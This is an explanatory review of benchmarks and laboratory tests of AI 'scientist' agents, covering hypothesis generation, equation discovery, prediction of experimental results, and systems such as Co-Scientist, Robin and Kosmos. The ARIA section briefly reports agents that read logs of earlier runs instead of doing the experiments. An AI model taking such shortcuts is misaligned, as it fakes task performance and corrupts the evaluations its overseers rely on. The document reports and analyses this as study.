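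No one has counted all the tools and theories that led to no major discovery, but Krauss's figures allow a rough comparison for methods. Methods make up 28% of prizewinning discoveries and 20% to 40% of ordinary papers, so a paper about a method seems about as likely as any other to win a Nobel Prize. The two figures cover different periods and use different definitions. The 28% also excludes prizes that other people won by using a method, and Krauss thinks most of a method's value lies in making such discoveries possible.

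## Benchmark tests: inferring rules from data and choosing the next experiment

Language models' training data covers famous discoveries, so asking a model to work out the structure of DNA would mostly test its memory. To find out whether a model can infer something new from data, researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with checkable answers. Some benchmarks take their data from a simulated world with invented rules. Others use real experiments that are too recent or obscure to be in the model's training data.

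### ARIA's virtual worlds

In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe Albert, an agent they built at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Albert explores five virtual worlds based loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and networks of cause and effect. Each world has around five rules, which differ from those on Earth, so textbook knowledge can mislead. ARIA keeps the rules secret so they don't end up in later models' training data.

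One language model plays all of Albert's roles. As the explorer, it takes baseline readings with the world's three to six instruments. As the theorist, it reads the results so far and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, each with an experiment to test it. As the director, it picks the hypothesis most worth testing, and as the technician, it runs that experiment without changing the plan. The theorist, director and technician steps then repeat. If the record grows too long for the model to process, a chronicler condenses the older part. The run ends when the director submits a theory or after 24 hours.

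Other models then count how many of the hidden rules the theory matches exactly, and people check a sample. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither found more than three rules in any of the other worlds, so GPT-5.5 found at most about 18 of the 25. Even so, scores had risen a good deal in the six months before the test.

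The scoring was lenient in two ways. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run, so a model that finds four rules in half of its runs and two in the other half would score four seven times out of eight. They also subtracted nothing for false rules, so a theory with three correct rules and two invented ones scores the same as a theory with only the three correct rules. The score is therefore a poor measure of what share of a model's proposed rules are correct, and in a real laboratory someone would have to spend time and materials finding out which ones were false.

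In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read the results there instead of doing the experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are relevant evidence, but the runs were no longer independent, so they now isolate each one.

### Forty ingredients and a budget

In ARIA's other benchmark, Alloy, the agent tries to make the best material it can rather than discover laws. It mixes 40 base compounds by setting 40 numbers between 0 and 1. Each experiment returns noisy estimates of the material's conductivity, hardness, thermal stability and corrosion resistance. The first 15 experiments carry no penalty, but each one after that lowers the final score. The agent finally submits one recipe, which the simulator scores without noise.

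The noise makes it harder to choose the best recipe. Suppose an agent tests 100 equally good recipes, and the readings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest reading will be about 12 points too high on average, so an agent that simply submits that recipe will usually get a lower score than the reading. It would do better to spend a few more experiments retesting the recipes with the highest readings.

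Rowstron and Chadha ran each model 50 times in each of four set-ups. In the simplest, the model could only call the instruments. In the others, it could also write and run programs, keep general advice from earlier runs, or do both. These additions helped surprisingly little. Some models used their programs to plan a few careful experiments near the best recipe so far. Others wrote large optimisers that compared hundreds of thousands of possible recipes and ran out of time or memory.

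Gemini 3.1 with programs made the best materials on average, but it ran about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. The difference hardly matters in a simulation, but if each experiment took a day, an attempt would take about five months with Gemini and five weeks with GPT-5.4. Which model is better therefore depends on how much time and money an experiment takes, and a benchmark has to set those amounts arbitrarily.

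### Altered laws of physics

ARIA's secrecy makes its results hard for others to check. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) guards against recall with a method that can be published. It changes an operator or a number in each of 12 well-known physical laws, such as the power of the distance in Newton's law of gravitation, so an agent that recites the textbook law gets the answer wrong. It also adjusts the units of the law's constant to keep the new equation dimensionally consistent. This produces 108 altered laws, each in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks.

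Suppose that the hidden law is

F = K m₁m₂ / r^1.5

with K equal to 4. The agent knows that it is looking for a force that depends on two masses and a distance. It chooses values for them, and the simulator returns the force:

| m₁ | m₂ | r | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 0.889 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 48 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 48 |

Under Newton's law, increasing the distance between the masses from 1 to 4 would divide the force by 16. Here it divides the force by 8, or 4^1.5, and increasing the distance from 1 to 9 divides the force by 27, or 9^1.5. Doubling either mass doubles the force. The agent might get the constant slightly wrong and submit F = 3.9 m₁m₂ / r^1.5.

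A language model then judges whether the submitted equation has the same form as the hidden one, ignoring the constant. In a check, this judge agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. The agent's answer passes, and Newton's law would fail. A separate score measures how far the predictions are from the true values:

error = √(mean of (ln(predicted + 1) − ln(actual + 1))²)

Over the first three rows of the table, the agent's equation has an error of 0.02, compared with 0.35 for Newton's law with the right K.

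In the harder settings, the agent might see only how an object moves along a line or around an orbit, and have to work back to the force using other equations that the task supplies. In 2025 GPT-5 solved 92.4% of the easiest tasks and 29.9% of the hardest. Zheng and colleagues also found that adding a very small amount of random noise to the data cut the accuracy of a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, by 13% to 15%. More noise lowered accuracy further but changed the error of the model's predictions relatively little, because the model often submitted a wrong equation that fitted nearly as well as the right one.

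Letting models write code helped the weak ones, whose poor arithmetic had limited them, but not the strong ones. GPT-4.1 rose from 5.3% to 16.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 48.3% to 37.6%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that strong models used the code to fit the first plausible equation and stopped searching for others. Refining too early may also explain some of the oversized optimisers in Alloy, although the budget contributed there too.

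The newest NewtonBench scores are from November 2026. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three lighter models with and without EpiCompass, a program that records the agent's hypotheses. After each experiment, EpiCompass marks whether the result supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each hypothesis so far, and the model updates its confidence in each. To add a hypothesis, the model drafts four and chooses one. The agent must review the whole record before it submits an answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by two of these models and by GPT-5.

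| Agent | Easiest tasks | Hardest tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | 92.4 | 29.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.7 | 7.4 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash with EpiCompass | 90.7 | 17.6 | 53.0 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.4 | 12.5 | 66.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B with EpiCompass | 94.4 | 16.7 | 72.1 |

With better record-keeping, a fairly small model now matches GPT-5's overall score from 2025, though not its score on the hardest tasks. Models rank differently on different benchmarks. Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse on NewtonBench than the older Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but it got 87.7% of the rate laws of simulated enzymes right, compared with 64.2% for the older model. On a third benchmark, where agents must infer the laws of motion of imaginary worlds from noisy particle tracks, no agent solved more than about 15% of the tasks on the first attempt.

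### Real data and familiar formulas

*LLM-SRBench* (2025) has 239 tasks designed to prevent recall in ways other than altering laws. In 111 of them, a program disguises a known law by solving it for one of its other variables, as *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes. Zheng and colleagues object that a model could still recall the law and rearrange it. The other 128 tasks combine known terms with invented but plausible ones. The best system at the time scored 31% on the benchmark.

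Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, directly measured how many published formulas models could recall. They collected 118 problems from current research in six disciplines, each with real data and at least one published formula. Before showing any data, they gave each of 14 models the names of the variables and asked it five times for the formula. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three of the five answers matched it. All 14 models recalled the same 11 formulas, and no model recalled any of another 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44.1%.

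With the real data, the models tried to beat the published formula on measurements that Huang and colleagues had held back. A score of 50 means a tie with the best published formula, and 100 means perfect prediction. GPT-6 averaged 51.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 48.9. GPT-6 beat the published formula in 59% of the problems whose formula no model could recall, so it was learning something from the data. It beat the formula in only 36% of the problems whose formula every model could recall, perhaps because famous formulas are harder to improve on.

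A formula can predict well without being scientifically valid. In a problem from nuclear physics, one model's best-fitting formula contained a peak that doesn't exist. Huang and colleagues checked the validity of every formula against conditions taken from the literature, such as how it should behave at extreme values. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also the more valid only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. A laboratory that chose between formulas by fit alone would often choose the less valid one.

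For each problem, Huang and colleagues also built a simulated version whose hidden law adds something new to the published formula. For instance, they might add a term for the energy that rock absorbs over distance to a formula for earthquake shaking. The simulator's noise imitates the scatter in the real data, so the test is more realistic than most simulations. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of the problems, and in 39% of those with a formula that no model had recalled. The average for all models was only 12% to 13%. For the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, all 14 models found the familiar part but missed the addition.

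Huang and colleagues also scored the formulas that each model tried along the way, and found that weaker models often tried formulas as good as the leading models' but submitted worse ones. They also ran GPT-5.4-mini repeatedly and had it choose among its own final answers, five at a time. In 60% of cases, it passed over a formula that was better than its choice on either fit or validity and no worse on the other. Formulas were plentiful here, as the sceptics say hypotheses are in general, but the weaker models were poor at choosing among them.

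### When the evidence contradicts the model

An agent may also fail by ignoring evidence it already has. Yu and colleagues classified the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 243 NewtonBench runs. In 25.1% of the runs, the model made claims that its own data didn't support, and in 15.7% it recognised that a result conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. EpiCompass reduced these shares to 19.8% and 9.5%. The share of runs in which the model considered too narrow a range of hypotheses fell less, from 16.9% to 14.8%.

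*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gives examples from other tasks. One agent retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, then guessed without consulting the list. Another proposed a structure that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured spectrum showed three. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the structure anyway. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite that study's overall figures. Across more than 25,000 runs, agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs, and in 26% they revised a belief because a result had refuted it.

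In the same study, the software around the model explained far less of the variation in success than the model's reasoning ability did. Bisht and colleagues infer that better software can't repair these failures, but the gains from EpiCompass suggest that it can repair some of them. Their study compared standard ways of letting a model call tools, whereas EpiCompass forces the model to check each hypothesis against each result.

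*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tests more directly whether agents rely on the data at all. The researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer from benchmark tasks, or reversed it so that it supported a different answer. When the evidence was missing, agents said that the data could not settle the question in only 35% of runs, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. A biologist might also distrust data that contradict well-established facts, but most of the agents that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. A high score on such a benchmark can therefore come partly from the model's prior knowledge.

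### Predicting the results of real experiments

If a model could reliably predict an experiment's result, the laboratory wouldn't need to run it. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SciPredict* with 405 tasks from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025, which is after the models' training data ends. They turned off web search so that the models couldn't look up the results. Each task describes the set-up and what was measured, and the model has to predict the result. In 40% of the tasks, it chooses from three or four options. In 28%, it gives a number, which has to fall within a range set by experts. In the rest, it writes a short answer, which another model grades against an expert's criteria.

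The 15 models answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts answering questions in their own subfields got about 20%. Guessing at random on the multiple-choice questions and getting everything else wrong would give 10% to 13%, so neither the models nor the experts did very well. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Published experiments may be harder to predict than routine ones, since journals prefer surprising results.

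The larger difference between experts and models was in judging which predictions to trust. Sehwag and colleagues asked people and models to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their confidence ratings were no better a guide to their accuracy.

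An expert's 80% accuracy could justify skipping some experiments, at least cheap ones whose results matter little. A model's 20% is too low for that, and its ratings don't help identify which predictions are right. But the models did better on questions that the human experts had rated as predictable, so a laboratory could have an expert pick out those questions and consult the model only on them.

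When experts supplied relevant facts from earlier papers, the models' accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average. It rose even when the models could already state the facts if asked. When the models wrote their own background notes, most did worse than they had without notes. The models could recall many of the useful facts but could not tell which ones were relevant.

In *Experiments or Outcomes?*, Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026) studied which information helps a model judge a hypothesis. They gave five models scientific claims and asked whether each was feasible, meaning consistent with established knowledge and with what experiments could show. The models saw each claim alone, with a description of the source paper's experiments, with the experiments' outcomes, or with both. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements on the main dataset.

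| Model | Claim only | With experiments | With outcomes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68 | 70 | 66 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 53 | 66 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 57 | 66 | 65 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65 | 57 | 66 | 66 |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that outcomes help more reliably than descriptions of experiments. The table supports a weaker version of this claim. Descriptions made four of the five models worse, by 5 to 14 points, while outcomes made little difference, mostly within the margin of error. Models given the outcomes were still wrong about a third of the time.

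A second dataset, in which every claim was feasible, suggests why descriptions of experiments lowered accuracy on the main dataset. On the second dataset, descriptions made the same four models more accurate, and GPT-4o rose from 79% to 98%. Apparently a description of a relevant-looking experiment made these models more likely to call a claim feasible, whether or not it was. Mohammadi and colleagues similarly found that models seldom checked whether an experiment really tested the claim. Incomplete evidence could also make a model less accurate than no evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 67% of the time when it saw only the claim, 48% when it also saw descriptions of half of the experiments, and 66% when it saw half of the outcomes as well. A scientist choosing the next experiment has a description of each candidate but not its outcome, and four of the five models did worst on the main dataset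 under that condition.

### Choosing what to do next

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests whether agents can choose the next step using records from real laboratories. Each of its 20 tasks reconstructs a moment when a drug discovery or genomics laboratory had to make a decision. The agent receives the records available at the time, but not the laboratory's interpretation or decision, and has to commit to a next step. Graders check the answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon work at Gamow Labs, which offers to produce such tasks for partners.

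GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, though GPT-6 Astra typically took 5 minutes per task and Claude Opus 5.5 took 35. Three other agents met between 18% and 30%. On average, the five agents met 47% of the criteria that involved identifying what something was, such as what a measurement represented, and 21% of those that involved choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

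In one task, the laboratory had four compounds that kill cells. Fifteen minutes after treatment, one had activated genes controlled by NF-κB, a protein involved in inflammation, far more than the others. Nobody had tested whether this activity caused the cells to die or merely accompanied their death. When asked for the next two experiments, four of the five agents designed a test of this but ranked it second. GPT-6 Astra met 4 of the 20 criteria. After Reilly and colleagues added a sentence telling it to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a correlate, it met 15.

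Another task concerned an enzyme called Tn5, which cuts DNA into pieces and attaches tags for sequencing. The laboratory had tried different amounts of enzyme for different times and measured the sizes of the resulting pieces. With more enzyme for two minutes, most pieces were around 210 letters long, and few were much longer. With half as much enzyme for five minutes, the most common size was 238 letters, but many pieces were over 1,000 because the enzyme had left some of the DNA uncut. All five agents chose the second condition because its most common size was larger, whereas the laboratory had chosen the first. When Reilly and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to judge each condition by its whole size distribution, it also chose the first.

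Reilly and colleagues tried a hint of this kind on five decisions that every agent had got wrong, and GPT-6 Astra got all five right. They conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't reliably use it. This fits the finding from *SciPredict* that models do better when someone restates facts they already know. But telling an agent to look for the difference between a cause and a bystander is a large part of what an experienced supervisor does. Reilly and colleagues also tested each hint only once.

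The scores probably understate how useful these agents would be. While building the benchmark, Reilly and colleagues reworked tasks that a model found too easy, which pushed the scores down. They also based the answer key on one laboratory's decisions without testing whether its choice was the best one, so an agent that proposed a different but equally good experiment would lose marks. Still, these limitations don't easily explain why the agents failed all 13 criteria about which experiment to do first. If the result holds up, models are currently weakest at choosing the first experiment, where good judgement would save the most laboratory time.

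### Different models, similar hypotheses

Bisht and colleagues tested whether a laboratory could get around one model's blind spots by asking several. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the same 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology, and asked each model ten times per paper for new hypotheses that would extend the work. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings got similar lists. A similarity of 1 means that two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

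For the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between two answers from the same model and 0.64 between two answers from models by different makers. For the biology papers, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. Bisht and colleagues also calculated an effective number of distinct hypotheses, which would be 1 for ten identical answers and 10 for ten entirely different ones. For a materials paper, ten answers from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct hypotheses, and ten answers from ten models amounted to 3.6. For a biology paper, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

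This affects the earlier calculation that, with a hit rate of 1 in 10, ten independent hypotheses have a 35% chance of all failing. If the ten are equivalent to only 3.6 independent hypotheses, that chance rises to about 68%. This estimate is rough because two hypotheses can sound alike and still differ in the detail that makes one of them true.

Bisht and colleagues suspect that the cause is a late stage of training, in which developers adjust models towards answers that human raters prefer. They didn't compare models before and after that stage, so the experiment can't confirm this. All the models had also read the same paper, which limits how different their answers could be. Ten scientists given the same paper might also produce much the same answers, but the experiment tested only models. However, scientists in different laboratories have usually read different things and had different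 experiments fail. Giving each model different unpublished data might therefore increase variety more than adding another model would.

### The trouble with scoring a hypothesis

A model's proposed equation can be checked against the hidden one, but most new hypotheses have no known answer to check against. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) instead used the hypotheses of published papers as the correct answers. For each of 1,323 papers, a model received the background, the research question and 16 hypotheses, one of which was the paper's own. When asked to rank them, GPT-5 put the paper's own hypothesis first 16.6% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing.

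Rajwal and colleagues also measured the probability a model assigned to the wording of each hypothesis, given the background and the question, and chose the most probable instead of asking the model to judge. Across seven smaller models and two versions of the method, this chose the real hypothesis 33% of the time. The best of the 14 combinations reached 53.1%, but the researchers selected it after seeing the results. It used the smallest model, with a billion parameters. Such a small model probably knows little science, so it may have been responding to differences in style between the real hypotheses and the decoys.

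Both methods reward a model for recognising what scientists chose to study, and neither shows whether the hypothesis was true or important. Models used as judges also tend to prefer familiar ideas, as Rajwal and colleagues note, so they may reject the hypotheses that would be most valuable if true. Human experts can make the same mistake. *Nature* rejected the 2005 paper in which Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a modified RNA letter makes messenger RNA much less likely to provoke an immune reaction. Pfizer's and Moderna's Covid-19 vaccines later relied on that finding.

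A false hypothesis can also be more useful than a true one, so a benchmark that grades hypotheses only on whether they are true can miss useful ones. In 1896 Henri Becquerel suspected that uranium salts gave off X-rays when sunlight made them glow. While waiting for a sunny day, he left some salts in a drawer on top of a wrapped photographic plate. He developed the plate anyway and found a strong image, even though the salts had been in the dark. Testing his mistaken hypothesis had led him to radioactivity.

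Simulations can also return only what their designers put in. Most of ARIA's worlds contain little or no random noise, and its virtual instruments never develop faults such as a leaking gasket. The available instruments can reveal every rule in ARIA's worlds, so an agent never meets two hypotheses that no existing technique can separate, which is when a new mode of observation matters most. High scores on ARIA would show that a model can reason well from measurements, but not that a real laboratory can make the right kind of measurements.

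## Laboratory tests of hypotheses proposed by language models

Since 2025, several groups have reported laboratory tests of new hypotheses from language models. The value of a result such as "three of the five drugs worked" depends on how many drugs the system proposed, who picked the five, and how many similar drugs would also have worked.

### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, which works mainly from published papers. A scientist types in a research goal with any constraints, and can attach documents. A generation agent then searches the web, summarises the papers it finds and writes the first hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between experts. A reflection agent reviews these hypotheses, discarding obviously weak ones without looking anything up and searching the literature on the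 rest. In its most thorough kind of review, it splits a hypothesis into separate assumptions and checks each one.

A ranking agent then runs the tournament. Every hypothesis has an Elo rating, as chess players do. The usual formula for the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

chance = 1/(1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

so a hypothesis with a rating of 1,400 should beat one with 1,200 about 76% of the time. In each match, a language model compares the two hypotheses, often by simulating a debate, and picks a winner. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if it started with the lower rating.

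Other agents group similar hypotheses, combine or simplify the highest-ranked ones, and turn recurring criticisms into advice that the software adds to every agent's instructions. Then the cycle repeats. Google DeepMind says most of the computing goes into checking hypotheses rather than producing them.

In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (*Nature*, May 2026), Gottweis, Weng and colleagues ran Co-Scientist on 203 research goals. The newest hypotheses had higher ratings than the earliest ones, and the ratings were still rising when the runs ended. But a language model awards the ratings by judging debates between hypotheses, so the rise shows only that later hypotheses win more debates, and they may not be any closer to the truth.

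The researchers also asked experts to rank the output of four AI systems on 11 goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is the best and 4 the worst. If the experts had ranked the outputs at random, each system would have averaged about 2.5, give or take 0.34. So this test gives very little evidence that experts prefer Co-Scientist's hypotheses to those of an ordinary model. All four systems date from early 2025 or before, and Co-Scientist ran on Gemini 2.0.

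### Leukaemia drugs in a dish

The team's first laboratory test concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs to match with 34 types of cancer, which makes 78,200 possible pairs. Oncologists chose five drugs to test from its 30 top-ranked candidates for leukaemia. Researchers grew leukaemia cells with different concentrations of each drug and measured how much it slowed their growth. Three of the five drugs, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, slowed the cells' growth.

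None of the three drugs was a great surprise. Pacritinib blocks the protein FLT3, and a mutation in FLT3 drives the growth of MOLM-13, one of the cell lines in the test. Cerivastatin is a cholesterol drug that its maker withdrew in 2001 after deaths from muscle breakdown, so a doctor could not simply prescribe it. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, halved the growth of some leukaemia cells at only 2 nanomolar, but it had already been tested in a clinical trial in leukaemia patients and had helped few of them.

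The patients in the failed trial had already had many treatments, and Gottweis and colleagues say that Co-Scientist responded to the failure by proposing binimetinib for newly diagnosed patients instead. When the researchers later asked it for a detailed clinical analysis, however, it recommended the drug for frail patients who had already had many treatments, because binimetinib avoids a dangerous interaction with common antifungal medicines. The paper presents both recommendations as strengths of the system, although they are for opposite groups of patients.

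The team then set a harder task by asking for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three from the ranked list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with misfolded proteins. The table shows the IC50, the concentration of KIRA6 that halved growth, for four leukaemia cell lines and for TK6, a non-leukaemic line used for comparison.

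| Cell line | IC50 (nanomolar) | Relative to TK6 |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | 10 | 0.06 |
| NOMO-1 | 144 | 0.8 |
| HL-60 | 870 | 4.8 |
| MOLM-13 | 1,750 | 9.7 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 | 1 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity between KG-1a and TK6, which might allow a dose that kills the cancer and spares other cells. HL-60 and MOLM-13 were less sensitive than the TK6 comparison cells, so a dose that halved the growth of those cancers would harm the TK6 cells more. The researchers suggest that KIRA6 works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. This is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and most of the evidence for it comes from one cell line.

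KIRA6 also blocks other proteins, including KIT, which drives some leukaemias. It may therefore have stopped the cells from growing for a reason other than the one Co-Scientist gave. To test this, a laboratory could remove IRE1α from the cells and see whether KIRA6 still stopped their growth. A chemist would need to know the answer to improve the drug.

Finally, the team tested seven combinations of drugs. Two drugs are synergistic if together they do more than their separate effects predict. If one drug stops 40% of cells growing and another stops 30%, and they act independently, together they should stop

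0.4 + 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.58

or 58%. Anything above that counts as synergy by this measure, one of several that the team used. The combinations were mostly synergistic in MOLM-13 cells. In KG-1a cells the results were mixed, and some drugs weakened each other. Searching for combinations is a good use of a system like this, since the 2,300 drugs make over 2.6 million pairs and no laboratory could test them all.

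### Liver fibrosis, and a comparison with an expert

Unlike the leukaemia tests, a very small test at Stanford University compared Co-Scientist's proposals with a human's. Gary Peltz's laboratory studies liver fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in a damaged liver. The researchers asked Co-Scientist which epigenetic changes (changes that affect whether a gene is active without altering its sequence) might turn liver cells into the kind that make scar tissue. They found drugs that act on each of its three top-ranked targets. Peltz chose two more targets himself from the literature.

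The laboratory tested the drugs on organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown from stem cells, and used live imaging to follow the scarring. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced the scarring without poisoning the cells, while drugs against Peltz's two targets did not. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States as a cancer treatment, which could allow a trial to start sooner.

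Five targets are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. If two of the five were always going to work, assigning three to Co-Scientist at random would give it both of them 30% of the time. The comparison also includes only one expert.

The finding may also not be new. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told New Scientist in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis. If he is right, Co-Scientist found something in the literature that a specialist had overlooked. That could still save a laboratory time, but it would not be a new explanation of the disease.

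The organoids also bear on whether experimental technique is the bottleneck. Peltz's group published this way of modelling fibrosis in 2021, and without it the researchers would probably have had to use animals or a simpler culture of liver cells. The hypotheses were quick to test because the same laboratory had already spent years developing the technique.

### Bacterial tails and the earlier papers

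The best-known Co-Scientist result is an explanation of how the same stretches of DNA can spread to different species of bacteria. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London study these stretches, called cf-PICIs, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell but has no tail, the part that a bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria) uses to attach to a cell and inject its DNA. Tails usually fit only certain bacteria, yet the researchers kept finding the same cf-PICIs in different species.

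The group had already found the answer in their experiments, but had not published it, when they asked Co-Scientist. The shells escape from a burst cell without tails, then pick up tails from various phages, and each kind of tail lets them enter different bacteria. The group gave Co-Scientist some background and asked how cf-PICIs come to exist in so many species. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages. It also offered several others, such as an interaction between the shell and the bacterial membrane.

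The test was clever because the researchers knew the right answer from experiments, but the model could not have read it. However, they had already published much of the relevant work. New Scientist reported that Co-Scientist's background material included the group's 2023 paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces were already in print and that the system had put them together.

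Co-Scientist had only a fairly short step left to make, from the idea that cf-PICIs take tails to the idea that they take them from phages of different species. The researchers had not made that step in 2023 because they believed that a cf-PICI could use only tails made in the same cell. According to New Scientist, Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it did not take this supposed limit into account. A system that tends to leave out such limits would sometimes leave out real ones too.

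Google's comparison of two days with about ten years is misleading, because the ten years include the experiments that showed the hypothesis was true and some of the work that Co-Scientist read. But Penadés told the BBC that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years. If that is right, the case counts against the view that technique is always the bottleneck, because a mistaken assumption had held the group back. The case is more like Swanson's work on fish oil than the discovery of a protein structure, where no theorist had the right answer.

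Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist has little access to failed experiments and that it relies on open-access papers, so it can miss earlier work behind paywalls. It may therefore present an already published hypothesis as new.

### Robin and the second round of experiments

FutureHouse's system, Robin, also starts with the literature but can then analyse new results. Ghareeb (2026) calls it the first system in biology to combine generating hypotheses and analysing experimental data in one continuous process. People did all the physical work. *Nature* published the paper on the same day as the Co-Scientist paper.

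The FutureHouse team gave Robin a disease to work on: dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells called the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) swallows debris from the light-sensing cells next to it. Robin read the literature and proposed treating the disease by making RPE cells swallow more. It also proposed an experiment to measure how much they swallow, then ranked drugs that might increase this amount. The researchers tested about ten of the drugs.

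The researchers used flow cytometry to measure how much fluorescent material the cells had swallowed. In this method, cells pass a laser one at a time and a detector records how brightly each glows. Cells that have swallowed more of the material glow more. Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, processed the measurements and found that Y-27632, a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased swallowing. Human analysts who worked from the same raw data reached the same conclusions.

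Robin then proposed an experiment to measure which genes the treated cells switched on. Finch's analysis of the results showed more activity in ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells, which suggests a mechanism and perhaps a new drug target. Robin also proposed a second list of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

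Robin comes closest of the cases here to the yeast researcher's full cycle, in which a result leads to the next hypothesis. But the step from one ROCK blocker to another is small, and a pharmacologist would probably have taken it too. The ABCA1 result is more interesting but less certain. The gene's increased activity might help the cells swallow more, or it might just happen at the same time. Blocking the pump and checking whether ripasudil still worked would help distinguish these possibilities.

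*An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, in The Scientist, reports that critics online called the ripasudil proposal obvious in retrospect. Andrew White, a FutureHouse founder, took that as a sign that people found it believable. Researchers had already investigated ROCK blockers for wet macular degeneration, but his team maintained that, as far as they knew, nobody had proposed them for the dry form. The team conceded that the idea was not a "move 37", the startling move AlphaGo played in its 2016 victory over a Go champion.

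FutureHouse (2025) has since added tests in RPE cells grown from human donors' stem cells, which resemble the eye more closely than a standard cell line does. It also describes a more unusual proposal from Robin, an experimental compound called KL001 that alters the cells' daily rhythm. FutureHouse says nobody has given KL001 to people, so it is much further from use in patients than ripasudil. Nature Asia notes that both would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

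### Kosmos and its audited statements

Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse. A user supplies a dataset and a broad objective. For up to 12 hours, agents analyse the data, search the literature and propose what to examine next, while a shared record stores what they learn. In an average run, the agents read about 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code. The final report links each statement to a paper or a piece of code so readers can check it.

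In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists use those links to check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, but the rate depended heavily on the type of statement.

| Type of statement | Share accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 57.9% |

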